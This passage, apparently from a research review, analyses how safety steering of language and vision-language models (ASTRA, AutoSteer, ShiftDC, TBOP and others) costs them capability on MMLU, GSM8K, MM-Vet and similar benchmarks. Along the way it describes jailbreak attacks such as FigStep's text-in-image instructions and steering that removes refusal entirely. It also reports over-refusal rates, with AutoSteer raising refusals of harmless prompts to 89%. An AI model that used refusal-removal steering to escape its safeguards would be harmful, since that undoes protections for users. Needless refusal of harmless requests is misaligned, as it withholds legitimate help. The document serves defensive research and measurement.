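The arithmetic scores were also unusually low before steering. Unsteered Llama 3.1 8B scored 45% on GSM8K in this study, compared with 79% in the tests by O'Brien and colleagues and 82% in *CircuitSteer*. The way Goyal and Daumé prompted the model or graded its answers may explain the low score. If so, the test could have missed a loss of arithmetic ability.

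*CircuitSteer* reports the smallest losses for strong steering. Its method selects SAE features in different layers that are active together on examples of a behaviour and point in roughly similar directions. For each layer, it averages the directions of the selected features, multiplies the average by a strength λ, and adds the result to the residual stream at that layer. The SAE is needed only to find the vectors, so steering involves no SAE reconstruction.

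| λ = −3 | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.0% | 43.0% | 23.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 64.1% | 82.4% | 80.0% |

These figures are encouraging, but the paper omits the number of questions and the behaviour steered. The second omission matters because the method's effect on fluency varied between behaviours. In a separate experiment at the same strength, steering cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 89% to 0%, but median perplexity rose from 13.4 to 35.7. That is 2.7 times its original value, and the main comparison had excluded any setting that raised perplexity above 1.5 times. Part of the rise may be harmless, since refusals are formulaic and therefore easy to predict.

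A λ of −3 may also be a gentler push than it sounds. Averaging eight unit vectors at right angles to one another gives a vector about 0.35 long, so multiplying by 3 gives a push of about 1.1. *CircuitSteer* used roughly eight features per layer in one Gemma experiment, so its steering strengths are not directly comparable with those of O'Brien and colleagues, who pushed along a single feature.

### Adding refusal and removing it

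The studies that found small capability losses mostly steered models away from a behaviour. Goyal and Daumé reduced over-refusal, *CircuitSteer* reduced toxicity, flattery and refusal, and Arditi and colleagues projected refusal out, with an average loss of less than one percent. O'Brien and colleagues steered towards refusal and found much larger losses. We can therefore infer little from the small losses about a defence that makes a model refuse more often.

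In SAE steering, switching a refusal feature off and turning it up could affect harmless questions differently. Steering changes the activation h to h' = h + (c − f)d, where f is the feature's current value, c is the value it is set to, and d is its direction. On a harmless question f is usually close to zero, so switching the feature off changes almost nothing, while setting it to 12 adds about 12d to the activation. AlphaSteer is designed to avoid this problem by keeping its refusal vector from acting on harmless prompts.

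The explanation does not apply to methods that add a fixed vector, because reversing the vector's sign does not change its length. The fair test for these methods is to steer the same model equally far towards refusal and away from it, then compare how much capability it loses in each direction.

### Knowledge and multi-step reasoning

Steering should hurt arithmetic word problems more than factual questions, because one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. If steering cuts the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 90%, accuracy drops by 8 points on a one-step question, but from 89% (0.98⁶) to 53% (0.90⁶) on a six-step problem.

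Raw scores make for an unfair comparison, since guessing earns 25% on MMLU and almost nothing on GSM8K. The table below therefore gives the share of the score above guessing that steering removed:

share lost = (unsteered − steered) / (unsteered − guessing)

| Model and intervention | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, refusal feature at 10 | 23% | 15% |
| Phi-3 Mini, refusal feature at 12 | 75% | 57% |
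| Llama 3.1 8B, feature A at 2.0 | 7% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feature A at 2.5 | 14% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feature B at 2.0 | 11% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feature B at 2.5 | 21% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feature B at 3.0 | 35% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *CircuitSteer* at λ = −3 | 7% | 3% |

Steering sometimes harms knowledge more than reasoning. In Phi-3 Mini, knowledge scores fell by a larger share than reasoning scores at both settings. In Llama, mild steering with feature B reduced knowledge more than arithmetic, and the GSM8K score rose by 5 points at a setting of 1.0. As steering grew stronger, arithmetic collapsed over a narrow range of strengths, while MMLU declined gradually. An engineer who checks only MMLU could choose a setting at which the model can no longer do arithmetic.

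Raj's 10-point average loss on GSM8K supports the same conclusion, but it overstates the contrast because the loss budget limited losses on the multiple-choice benchmarks but not on GSM8K.

At extreme steering strengths, neither benchmark measures ability. With feature A at 8, Llama scored 1.7% on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have largely stopped giving valid answer letters.

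### Larger and newer models

There is little evidence on larger models. O'Brien and colleagues, Goyal and Daumé, and Siu and colleagues all tested models only up to about eight billion parameters. Siu and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to predict results for models many times larger. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, but only to remove refusal.

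*CircuitSteer* tests one newer and larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. Steering reduced its toxicity and kept perplexity within about 10% of normal, but the researchers did not run MMLU or GSM8K on it. They tested no models with 70 billion parameters or more because public multi-layer SAE collections stop at 27 billion.

None of these studies measured how much capability a recent reasoning model loses when it is steered toward refusal. Such a model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Steering that many tokens gives errors more chances to build up, but the model can also correct its own mistakes, and it is unclear which effect would be larger.

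## What safety steering costs models that see images

ASTRA and AutoSteer are steering defences for vision-language models, and both aim not to affect answers to harmless questions. The fullest measurements of their side effects come from Park and colleagues, who tested them on five models alongside their own defence, MoRAS. MoRAS steers a model towards refusal in proportion to a request's estimated risk. In these tests, ASTRA lowered the models' total MM-Vet scores by between 0.8 and 15.7 points, and the abilities that declined differed from model to model.

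### How ASTRA works

ASTRA compares the model's activation h with h₀, its average activation while describing 21 ordinary photographs. When the cosine between h − h₀ and the harmful direction v is positive, ASTRA subtracts α × cosine × |h| along v. Wang and colleagues steer at one layer, the 14th in 7-billion-parameter models and the 20th in 13-billion-parameter ones, with α between 5 and 15.

ASTRA subtracts much more than the component along v, although it is usually called a projection method. Suppose |h| is 100, h is 20 away from h₀, and the cosine between h − h₀ and v is 0.1. The component of h − h₀ along v is 20 × 0.1 = 2. With α = 5, ASTRA subtracts 5 × 0.1 × 100 = 50, which is 25 times as much. The activation ends up far on the other side of the average.

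Wang and colleagues steer only the tokens that the model generates, not those of the image or the question. A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so steering the answer cannot change the activations of the image. The model can still use what it encoded about the image when it generates the answer.

The design also affects which tests can detect a loss. A model computes the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt. If ASTRA steers only new tokens, it doesn't change that first word, so a test with one-word answers would show almost no effect. Park and colleagues' comparison did find changes in scores on such tests, so either their version also steered the last prompt token or some replies were several words long.

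### How AutoSteer works

AutoSteer first decides whether a request is harmful, and then either pushes the model towards a refusal or does nothing. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, built it in three steps:

1. **Choose a layer.** They took pairs of sentences that differed in harmfulness but little else, and subtracted one activation from the other. They chose the layer where these differences pointed in the most similar directions, which was layer 20 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B.
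2. **Train a classifier.** A small network reads the activation at that layer and estimates the probability that the input is harmful. It learned from 3,000 harmful and 3,000 safe examples.
3. **Train a refusal matrix.** They trained a matrix W on harmful requests so that applying it makes the model apologise and decline.

The matrix acts at the very end of the network. A model scores each possible next word by multiplying its final activation h by that word's vector e. When the estimated probability exceeds 0.5, AutoSteer replaces e with e + εWe, where ε sets the strength. The word's score becomes

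h·(e + εWe) = (h + εWᵀh)·e

This is the same as steering the final activation by εWᵀh, as the right-hand side shows. Below the threshold, nothing changes. The classifier's estimates cluster near 0 and 1, so in practice AutoSteer is either on or off.

AutoSteer therefore doesn't reduce accuracy on a harmless question unless the classifier mistakes it for a harmful one. In Wu and colleagues' own tests on LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy was identical with and without AutoSteer on RealWorldQA (questions about everyday scenes) and MMMU (college-level questions with images), probably because the classifier never flagged any of the questions. With the matrix always on, accuracy fell by 1.0 points on RealWorldQA and 0.6 points on MMMU, or five and three questions out of 500. However, they had also used RealWorldQA as their safe examples when comparing classifiers at different layers, so it was not a fresh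 test of false alarms.

### Losses on five models

Three of the benchmarks in Park and colleagues' comparison matter most here:

- **MM-Vet** needs written answers. GPT-4 marks each of the 218 from 0 to 1, and each question counts towards one or more of six abilities.
- **GQA** asks about objects, their properties and their positions in photographs. Its answers are usually a word or two.
- **MME** asks yes-or-no questions. Its perception half covers objects, text and the identification of particular things, and its cognition half covers common sense, arithmetic, translation and code.

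The table gives MM-Vet scores before and after ASTRA. "Writing" is the benchmark's language generation score.

| Model | Recognition | Text reading | Knowledge | Writing | Spatial | Maths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.0 → 42.6 | 26.9 → 18.5 | 16.2 → 17.7 | 21.8 → 17.5 | 26.7 → 22.9 | 11.5 → 7.7 | 30.5 → 28.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.7 → 46.7 | 32.2 → 27.9 | 20.7 → 20.9 | 21.6 → 22.1 | 36.1 → 32.9 | 11.2 → 7.7 | 35.6 → 34.8 |
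| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 59.3 → 40.5 | 52.3 → 41.5 | 41.5 → 22.1 | 44.9 → 22.9 | 50.7 → 39.6 | 38.1 → 50.0 | 52.8 → 37.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 60.2 → 46.4 | 40.8 → 39.4 | 45.2 → 35.8 | 41.1 → 29.4 | 39.7 → 39.7 | 22.7 → 18.8 | 48.7 → 40.1 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 56.1 → 51.1 | 53.4 → 55.3 | 37.3 → 29.4 | 43.4 → 33.6 | 47.7 → 51.3 | 26.9 → 32.7 | 50.1 → 47.8 |

The total score fell on all five models, but no single subscore fell on all of them. The two LLaVA-1.5 models scored lower on text reading and spatial understanding and slightly higher on recognition. The other three scored lower on recognition, knowledge and writing.

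Much of the difference in the size of the losses may come from the settings. Park and colleagues tuned ASTRA on four of the models and used the original implementation on LLaVA-1.5-13B. They chose α = 5 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 10 for InternLM-XComposer, but 50 for LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen-VL-Chat, the two models with the largest losses. Two random directions typically have a cosine of 0.016, which gives a relative strength of 0.8 when multiplied by 50. ASTRA could therefore move an activation by most of its own length even if it resembled v only by chance.

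Losses look smaller at the strengths that Wang and colleagues recommend. On 100 MM-Vet questions, they report that the total score of Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 49.1 to 48.7, and that of MiniGPT-4, an older 13-billion-parameter model, rose from 19.4 to 20.6. The large losses on LLaVA-OneVision therefore aren't a fair estimate of how much capability ASTRA removes as its designers used it. But Park and colleagues picked the strengths that best stopped attacks without too much damage. If a gentler setting fails to protect LLaVA-OneVision, the fact that it does less damage is of little use.

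They also chose the settings using MM-Vet, then reported MM-Vet scores for those same settings. This would tend to make ASTRA's losses look smaller than they are, which works against the worry that a rival's test would exaggerate them.

Most models lost less with AutoSteer. MM-Vet totals fell by 0.1 points on LLaVA-1.5-13B, 1.2 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 3.4 on InternLM-XComposer, 4.8 on Qwen-VL-Chat and 5.3 on LLaVA-OneVision. On LLaVA-OneVision, all six subscores fell by 8% to 15% of their original values. A switch that wrongly triggered refusals on about one question in ten would produce roughly that pattern.

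Two other results support this explanation. AutoSteer cut the rate of successful attacks on LLaVA-OneVision from 15.1% to 0.2% on SPA-VL, a set of harmful questions about images, so it clearly made the model refuse more. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised the refusal rate for OR-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless from 23.4% to 89.3%, while the rate under ASTRA was 24.2%. Park and colleagues measured over-refusal only on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so refusals are a likely but unconfirmed explanation for the other models.

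### How much of the pattern is noise

Some of the subscores depend on very few questions. The published figures suggest 26 for maths and 96 for text reading. Every maths score in the comparison fits 26 questions, each marked in tenths of a point, as do the maths scores that *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives to two decimal places for a different model.

On that count, the fall in LLaVA-1.5-7B's maths score from 11.5 to 7.7 means it answered two questions correctly instead of three. LLaVA-OneVision's rise from 38.1 to 50.0 means about three more correct answers. Two defences that rely on safety prompts also raised LLaVA-OneVision's maths score, to 46.2 and 42.3, so the improvement probably wasn't specific to ASTRA's vector.

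With steering, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost eight marks out of 96 on text reading. The likelihood of a loss like this arising by chance depends on how many answers changed. If steering spoiled eight answers and fixed none, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If it spoiled 14 and fixed six, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Publishing the marks for each question would show how many answers changed. The 13-billion-parameter model lost four marks, which is some further evidence that the effect is real, though the two models are closely related.

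Total scores are only slightly steadier. When *REVIS* varied the strength of its method in six steps, the MM-Vet total moved between 69.5 and 73.1 with no consistent trend. ASTRA lowered the totals of the two LLaVA-1.5 models and InternLM-XComposer by less than that 3.6-point range.

LLaVA-OneVision's loss of 34 marks out of 218 is almost certainly real. Even if steering had flipped half of the answers between right and wrong at random, the total would typically have moved by only about 10 marks. Qwen-VL-Chat's loss of 19 marks is probably real too.

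### Text reading and attacks that use text

Some of ASTRA's success on LLaVA-1.5 may come from the model losing its ability to read text in images. FigStep, one of the attacks in the comparison, prints a harmful instruction inside an image and asks the model to fill in the details, so a model that cannot read the text cannot follow the instruction. Park and colleagues used FigStep to measure safety when they tuned ASTRA, so their procedure could have favoured settings that impair reading.

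The attack results for LLaVA-1.5-7B fit this idea. ASTRA cut FigStep's success rate from 59.3% to 14.2%, but the rate on SPA-VL only from 47.2% to 41.5%. Similarly, on LLaVA-1.5-13B, which was not tuned, FigStep's rate fell from 61.6% to 16.0%, and the rate on SPA-VL from 40.8% to 35.1%.

An example from Wang and colleagues also suggests that safety steering may impair perception. They showed LLaVA-1.5-13B a street scene with a phrase about evading taxes printed underneath, and asked for the steps of the activity named in the phrase. The unsteered model read the phrase and offered a plan. The steered model described a man walking past a bus and advised him to watch the traffic. Its answer was harmless but showed no sign that it had read the phrase.

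Impaired reading explains ASTRA's protection less well on other models. On Qwen-VL-Chat, ASTRA cut the FigStep attack's success rate from 52.4% to 28.8%, while text reading fell by only 1.4 points. On InternLM-XComposer, the success rate fell from 22.6% to 14.6%, while text reading improved. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a steered Qwen2-VL quoted the harmful phrase in the image and then declined to help. Impaired reading can therefore explain at most part of ASTRA's protection, and perhaps only on models that are weaker at reading text, such as LLaVA-1.5.

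Park and colleagues made harmless versions of the FigStep images for a separate analysis, and these would make it easy to check whether a steered model still reads images. One version has a heading about making pizza dough. If the steered model can't fill in that recipe either, it has stopped reading the image, and its low attack success rate overstates how well it recognises harm.

### Seeing, answering and refusing

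On LLaVA-OneVision, ASTRA lowered the GQA score only from 62.8 to 62.3 but reduced the MM-Vet total by 15.7 points. The writing subscore also fell by about half, which suggests that the model can still see but has become bad at writing answers.

However, GQA is a weak test here because its answers are so short that ASTRA has little chance to affect them, and its questions are mostly about everyday objects. MME's answers are just as short, yet the model's perception score on it fell from 1,560.9 to 1,406.4 out of 2,000. Guessing would earn about 750 points, so the model lost about 19% of its score above guessing.

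The results may differ because the two tests require different abilities. MME includes text, landmarks, famous people and works of art, which a model must recognise by name. ASTRA also cut LLaVA-OneVision's knowledge score on MM-Vet from 41.5 to 22.1. The model may still have seen the landmark but failed to recall its name. Steering may instead have made it stop answering with a plain "yes" or "no", which would lower its MME score without any loss of perception. Scores for each MME subtask and a count of malformed replies would help to distinguish these explanations.

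Refusals are a less likely cause. If ASTRA had made LLaVA-OneVision refuse a large share of harmless questions, the model should also have refused many more harmful ones. But the success rate of attacks fell only from 15.1% to 11.3% on SPA-VL, and from 16.7% to 16.2% on JOOD, a set of attacks that blend harmful and harmless images.

### The same losses from steering against hallucination

Steering for a purpose unrelated to harm has produced almost the same losses. *REVIS* studies object hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the picture. It tested a competing method, VTI, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. VTI takes the difference between the average activations for accurate and hallucinated captions and adds it at every layer on every input.

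| Change in MM-Vet score | ASTRA on LLaVA-OneVision-7B | VTI on Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | −18.8 | −17.1 |
| Text reading | −10.8 | −9.8 |
| Knowledge | −19.4 | −18.7 |
| Writing | −22.0 | −21.3 |
| Spatial | −11.1 | −7.3 |
| Maths | +11.9 | +4.2 |
| Total | −15.7 | −13.8 |

The two vectors come from different data and have different purposes, but they cause nearly the same pattern of losses. It is therefore risky to conclude from the LLaVA-OneVision results that the harmful direction contains knowledge or writing ability. Many directions might do the same damage if the push is strong enough. Both models are built on Qwen language models, so they may also share weak points. The text-reading loss on LLaVA-1.5-7B follows a different pattern and may need a different explanation.

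Results on the short-answer tests also followed the same pattern as under ASTRA. VTI hardly affected POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture. Accuracy rose from 89.3% to 89.4% on the easiest version and fell from 87.1% to 85.3% on the hardest. But the MME perception score fell from 1,716 to 1,492, a loss of 23% of the points above what guessing would earn.

Longer captions even reversed VTI's benefit. When captions were limited to 64 tokens, VTI cut the share that mentioned an absent object from 14% to 9%. With a limit of 512 tokens, VTI raised the share from 31% to 35%.

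Steering of this kind doesn't have to make a model less capable. *REVIS* starts with a vector for visual information, the difference between activations with and without the image. It removes the part that lies along the direction for the model's tendency to guess, then adds the rest at one late layer, only when the activation looks likely to lead to a hallucination. With this method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's total score on MM-Vet rose from 70.2 to 72.2, and the share of long captions that mention an object not in the image fell from 31% to 25%.

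The method gave those results at layer 27, but the choice of layer mattered a great deal. At layer 23, with the same strength, the MM-Vet total fell to 60.4 and average accuracy on POPE fell from 88.2% to 81.9%. A short-answer test of visual perception such as POPE can therefore reveal damage when an intervention reaches the relevant computation, so VTI's nearly unchanged POPE scores are more informative than the GQA scores under ASTRA.

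The condition on when to steer also mattered, at least for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Without it, the model repeated itself endlessly when describing images and scored a total of 28.8 on MM-Vet instead of 33.5.

### A test to separate seeing from answering

Comparing GQA with MM-Vet changes the questions, answer length and scoring all at once. A better test would keep the questions the same and vary whether the model gets the picture or a written description, and whether it must give a short or a long answer. The description would need to contain everything required to answer, including a copy of any text in the image.

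| Where steering lowers the score | Likely damage |
|---|---|
| With pictures, for both short and long answers | Getting information from the image |
| For long answers, with both pictures and descriptions | Composing an answer |
| In all four conditions | Knowledge, reasoning or general disruption |
| Only for long answers about pictures | Going back to the image while writing |

The last row could plausibly apply to ASTRA. The image tokens' activations are intact, but a steered answer token may no longer retrieve the right information from them. The model has to attend to the image tokens more often when the answer is longer.

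For a fair comparison, the steering must also act on the last token of the prompt, or it won't affect short answers. Its strength should be the same in all four conditions, and refusals and malformed replies should be counted separately. Repeating the test with a random vector that is equally disruptive would show how much of the loss is not specific to the safety vector. Several hundred questions per condition should be enough to detect a loss as large as LLaVA-OneVision's, but detecting a loss of two or three points would take more.

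If steering turns out to impair how the model gets information from the image, a further experiment could locate the damage. Researchers could record what attention brings in from the image tokens in an unsteered run and insert it into the steered run at the same layers. If this restores the correct answers, the steered model was failing to retrieve the information; otherwise, it was retrieving the information but failing to use it.

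### Pointing and bounding boxes

Many vision-language models can also mark a point or draw a box around an object. A robot may reach for that spot, or a software agent may click on it, so a wrong answer can do more harm than a clumsy sentence. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Park and colleagues used a benchmark that requires coordinates. The closest measure in their results is MM-Vet's spatial score, which under ASTRA fell on three models, stayed the same on one and rose on one.

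Steering may hurt pointing because models often write coordinates as numbers from 0 to 1,000, one token at a time. If steering turns 369 into 469, the edge of a bounding box moves by a tenth of the picture, yet the reply still looks well formed. The damage would depend on which digits changed, since an error in the last digit would make no practical difference.

The best evidence so far on how safety interventions affect pointing comes from fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, and this evidence may not apply to steering. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained two models to refuse harmful requests to mark parts of an image with points or boxes. They measured ordinary pointing on PointArena, a set of 982 tasks where a point is correct if it falls inside the target.

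With the full training mixture, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate went from 65.5% to 65.4%, and no subskill changed by more than 3.5 points. VisionReasoner-7B's success rate rose from 62.4% to 64.1%. The mixture contained 1,548 ordinary examples with coordinates and 120 to 240 refusals. Without any training examples with coordinates, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate fell to 6.7%.

That collapse probably has little to do with visual perception. The image encoder was frozen, so the language model received the same visual tokens as before. When the refusals in the same mixture instead kept the usual coordinate format but gave a meaningless box in the corner of the image, the success rate was 52.5%. Keeping the format preserved most of the ability, which suggests that the model had mainly lost its tendency to answer with coordinates. Tests of pointing under steering should therefore count missing coordinates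 separately from wrong ones.

Safety steering increased over-refusal more than it hurt pointing performance. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless image questions that can look alarming, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. When Shayegani and colleagues left out the harmless examples meant to prevent over-refusal, the model refused every harmless pointing request in one of their tests.

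Their results also cast doubt on defences that act only when they detect harm. Across five models, the average refusal rate for directly harmful requests was 62.9% when the answer was text, but 19.4% when the same request asked for a point or box. Inside VisionReasoner-7B, the activations for harmful pointing requests were close to those for harmless prompts. A classifier like AutoSteer's, trained on requests for text, might therefore miss many of them. The defence would then seem to leave ordinary pointing unimpaired, but only because it would rarely act on any pointing request, including the harmful ones.

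## Checking whether the harmful direction carries useful information

Projection damages a task when the direction it removes overlaps with one the model needs for that task. The model may represent harmfulness in a direction close to a useful one, and then some loss is hard to avoid. The overlap can also come from the examples researchers used to compute the direction, in which case better examples will fix it.

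### How much an overlap costs

Suppose that a later layer detects written text by computing w·h, where h is the activation and w is a unit vector. Call w·h the task's readout. Projection replaces h with h − (v·h)v, so

change in readout = −(w·v)(v·h)

The factor w·v is the cosine between the two directions. If either w·v or v·h is zero, the task loses nothing.

In the simplest case the activation contains only the text signal, with strength s, so h = sw. If θ is the angle between the directions, then v·h = s cos θ, and the new readout is

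s − s cos²θ = s(1 − cos²θ)

The share of the signal that survives is therefore 1 − cos²θ.

| Cosine between v and w | Signal lost | Signal that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 (typical of random directions in 4,096 dimensions) | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |

A cosine of 0.1 between the harmful direction and a useful one is six times what we would expect by chance, but removing the harmful direction then removes only 1% of the useful signal. The cosine would have to be about 0.58 to remove a third of it.

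A small cosine can matter much more in real activations, which contain many signals at once. For example, a menacing photograph of a sign might have a text signal of 5, a harmful component of 30 and a cosine of 0.1. The harmful component adds 0.1 × 30 = 3 to the text readout, making it 8. Projection brings the readout back to about 5, which is an improvement. But if other parts of the activation were already cancelling the extra 3, the readout was 5 to begin with, and projection lowers it to about 2, a loss of 60%. The cosine is the same in both cases, so it is not enough on its own to predict whether removal will help or hurt.

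If an intervention removes several directions at right angles to one another, the share of the signal lost is the sum of their squared cosines with w, so removing ten directions that each have a cosine of 0.2 with w removes 40% of the signal. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that the visual safety signal is spread over more dimensions than the text one, even after a comparison with random directions. Editing visual safety could therefore remove more useful signal than editing textual safety.

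### Superposition

Some overlap is unavoidable when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks.

However, superposition alone forces very little overlap between features. If a network spread 100,000 features as evenly as possible over 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between two of them would be about 0.015, no more than between random directions. The loss is serious only if features cluster more closely than this.

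Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that features in language models do cluster, so that steering towards one cluster disturbs many features at once. They define the damage from a change Δ as the average of (f·Δ)² over the directions f of all the features that the steering should leave alone. For projection, this gives

damage = (v·h)² × average of (f·v)²

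Nobody has a complete list of features, so Nguyen and colleagues use ordinary activations in place of the f's. The second factor then measures how far ordinary activations extend along v, which can be computed by running general text through the model. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this measure of damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. If the settings differed mainly in steering strength, these correlations are weaker evidence for the measure, because stronger steering raises almost any measure of damage and also lowers accuracy.

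### Contaminated directions

Irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless examples end up in a difference of means too. Suppose that 80% of the harmful images contain printed text, but only 20% of the harmless ones do. If printed text adds 5 to an activation's first number and harmfulness adds 4 to its second, the difference of means is

r = ((0.8 − 0.2) × 5, 4) = (3, 4)

and dividing by its length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). This is the direction from the street sign example, where projection removed 36% of the text signal. In this model harmfulness and text don't overlap at all, and the whole loss comes from the choice of images. If half of each set contained text, v would be (0, 1) and reading would lose nothing.

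This kind of contamination is a risk for vision-language models, because popular sets of harmful images, such as FigStep, consist of printed instructions. It is a less obvious explanation for ASTRA's text-reading losses, since ASTRA's vector came from altered photographs.

Random variation between examples can contaminate a direction too. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measure it with a signal-to-noise ratio:

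ratio = |r|² / (total variance of the harmful activations + total variance of the harmless ones)

In a test on artificial activations with a known true direction, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction, and almost no relation to how closely the features were packed. But the irrelevant features in this simulation varied in the same way in both sets. If every harmful image contains text and no harmless image does, the text makes r longer and raises the ratio. A high ratio therefore helps to rule out noise, but not a systematic difference between the sets.

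The wording of the examples can also affect a steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared seven prompt formats for computing steering vectors for Llama 2 7B. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, so each probably contained a component that came from the prompt format and was unnecessary for steering.

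The best protection is to use pairs of examples that differ almost only in whether they are harmful. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built 57 pairs of requests that differ in one word, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" the railing at a cliff edge. They also built 60 pairs of images that differ only inside a small region, where a traffic light turns red or a crack appears in a helmet. They asked three vision-language models whether each combination of image and request was safe, and computed one direction from the text pairs and another from the image pairs.

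The two directions had a cosine of 0.92 in all three models, about the same as the cosine between directions from two random halves of the same kind of pair. Neither set can therefore have added much that was specific to it. The researchers also reversed the instruction so that "Yes" meant unsafe. In the two models with reported results, the direction stayed similar, with cosines of 0.67 to 0.80, so it mostly reflected safety rather than the answer word.

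Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also found that plain questions about the same images, such as whether the light is red, use a different direction from questions about safety. This is encouraging for editing one direction while keeping the other, although different directions can still overlap.

### Splitting the effect of an image

Adding an image to a request changes the activation in many ways, and only some of them concern safety. Zou and colleagues designed a defence called ShiftDC to separate the safety-related changes from the rest. ShiftDC uses their text-only safety direction, which images cannot affect. Its unit vector, s, points from unsafe requests to safe ones.

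When a request arrives with an image, ShiftDC has the model write a caption and runs the request again with the caption in place of the image. The difference between the two activations is the shift that the image caused:

m = h(with image) − h(with caption)

ShiftDC then removes only the part of this shift that lies along s:

h' = h(with image) − (m·s)s

The result has the same safety component as the captioned version, while everything else that the image contributed stays in place.

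ShiftDC can remove much less of the activation than ordinary projection. Suppose a harmless request has a component of 3 along s with the caption and 3.5 with the image. Projection would remove all 3.5, but ShiftDC removes only the 0.5 difference. A task whose direction has a cosine of 0.5 with s would lose 1.75 from its readout under projection and 0.25 under ShiftDC. If a harmful request scores −4 with the caption and +1 with the image, ShiftDC returns the score to −4, while projection would set it to zero, which is neither safe nor unsafe.

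The shift along s seems to matter for safety. For attacks that succeeded, the average image shift had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the safety direction, compared with less than 0.2 for attacks that failed. Even blank images moved activations towards "safe".

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC cut the success rate of FigStep attacks from 62.4% to 8.5%. On MM-SafetyBench, a broader set of harmful requests with images, it cut the rate from 70.5% to 43.6% for images that combined a generated picture with printed text. The MME perception score stayed at 1,507.4, and the MM-Vet total went from 30.5 to 30.4. The largest MM-Vet loss across the four models tested was 1.2 points. The unchanged MME score suggests that ShiftDC altered very few answers to harmless questions, which is the expected result if the caption and the image agree about safety.

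The method depends on the caption, though. If the caption leaves out a crack in a helmet, ShiftDC gives the activation the safety component of a request about an undamaged helmet. This could erase information about a danger that the model had detected in the image.

### When removal improves the scores

In *Two Birds, One Projection*, Han, Seol and colleagues (2026) removed directions from a model's activations and found that the model became both safer and more accurate. Using a method called TBOP, they ran each text request once on its own and once with a blank image, and took the difference between the two activations. They extracted the 32 directions that explained most of the variation in these differences, then projected those directions out.

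On LLaVA-1.6-7B, attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell from 38.86% to 5.09%, and the MME score rose from 1,715 to 1,870. Han and colleagues conclude that adding any image introduces a distortion that harms both safety and perception, so removing the distortion helps both.

The directions were computed from 20% of MM-SafetyBench and 10% of MME, then tested on the remaining questions. Because those questions come from the same two benchmarks, results on other benchmarks are better evidence. Attack success on HADES, another set of harmful images, fell from 39.06% to 5.48%, and accuracy on ScienceQA's multiple-choice science questions rose from 57.2% to 63.1%. The MM-Vet total rose by only 2.1 points, which could be noise.

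A further experiment casts doubt on the idea of one shared distortion. Han and colleagues computed the directions from each benchmark separately:

| Questions used to compute the directions | Attack success | MME |
|---|---|---|
| None (no steering) | 38.56% | 1,686.7 |
| MME only | 36.54% | 1,740.1 |
| MM-SafetyBench only | 7.10% | 1,776.5 |
| Both | 5.09% | 1,870.2 |

Directions from the harmless MME questions lowered attack success by only 2 points, compared with 31 for directions from the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench. If a blank image distorted every request in the same way, the two reductions should have been similar. Most of the protection must therefore come from something specific to harmful requests, perhaps the way a blank image weakens the model's tendency to refuse them. But directions from harmful requests also improved performance on MME, so the two sets of directions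 have something in common.

The cosines fit this mixed evidence. Han and colleagues call the main directions for harmful and harmless questions consistent because their cosine is about 0.6. But by the formula above, removing one would leave 64% of a signal along the other.

It is also doubtful that TBOP improves perception. It changes the activation of the last input token after the final layer, where that activation is used only to choose the first word of the answer, which on MME is "yes" or "no". When the researchers strengthened the distortion instead of removing it, LLaVA answered "no" more and more often. Removing the distortion may therefore correct a bias towards "no" without improving perception. Counting the "yes" answers before and after steering would test this.

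The first word also affects safety, because a reply that starts with an apology usually continues as a refusal. The researchers also stopped generation whenever TBOP's output contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so the model could not apologise and then comply. They describe this rule only for TBOP. If the unsteered model ran without it, some of the fall in attack success may come from the rule.

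### When the same kind of direction is useful

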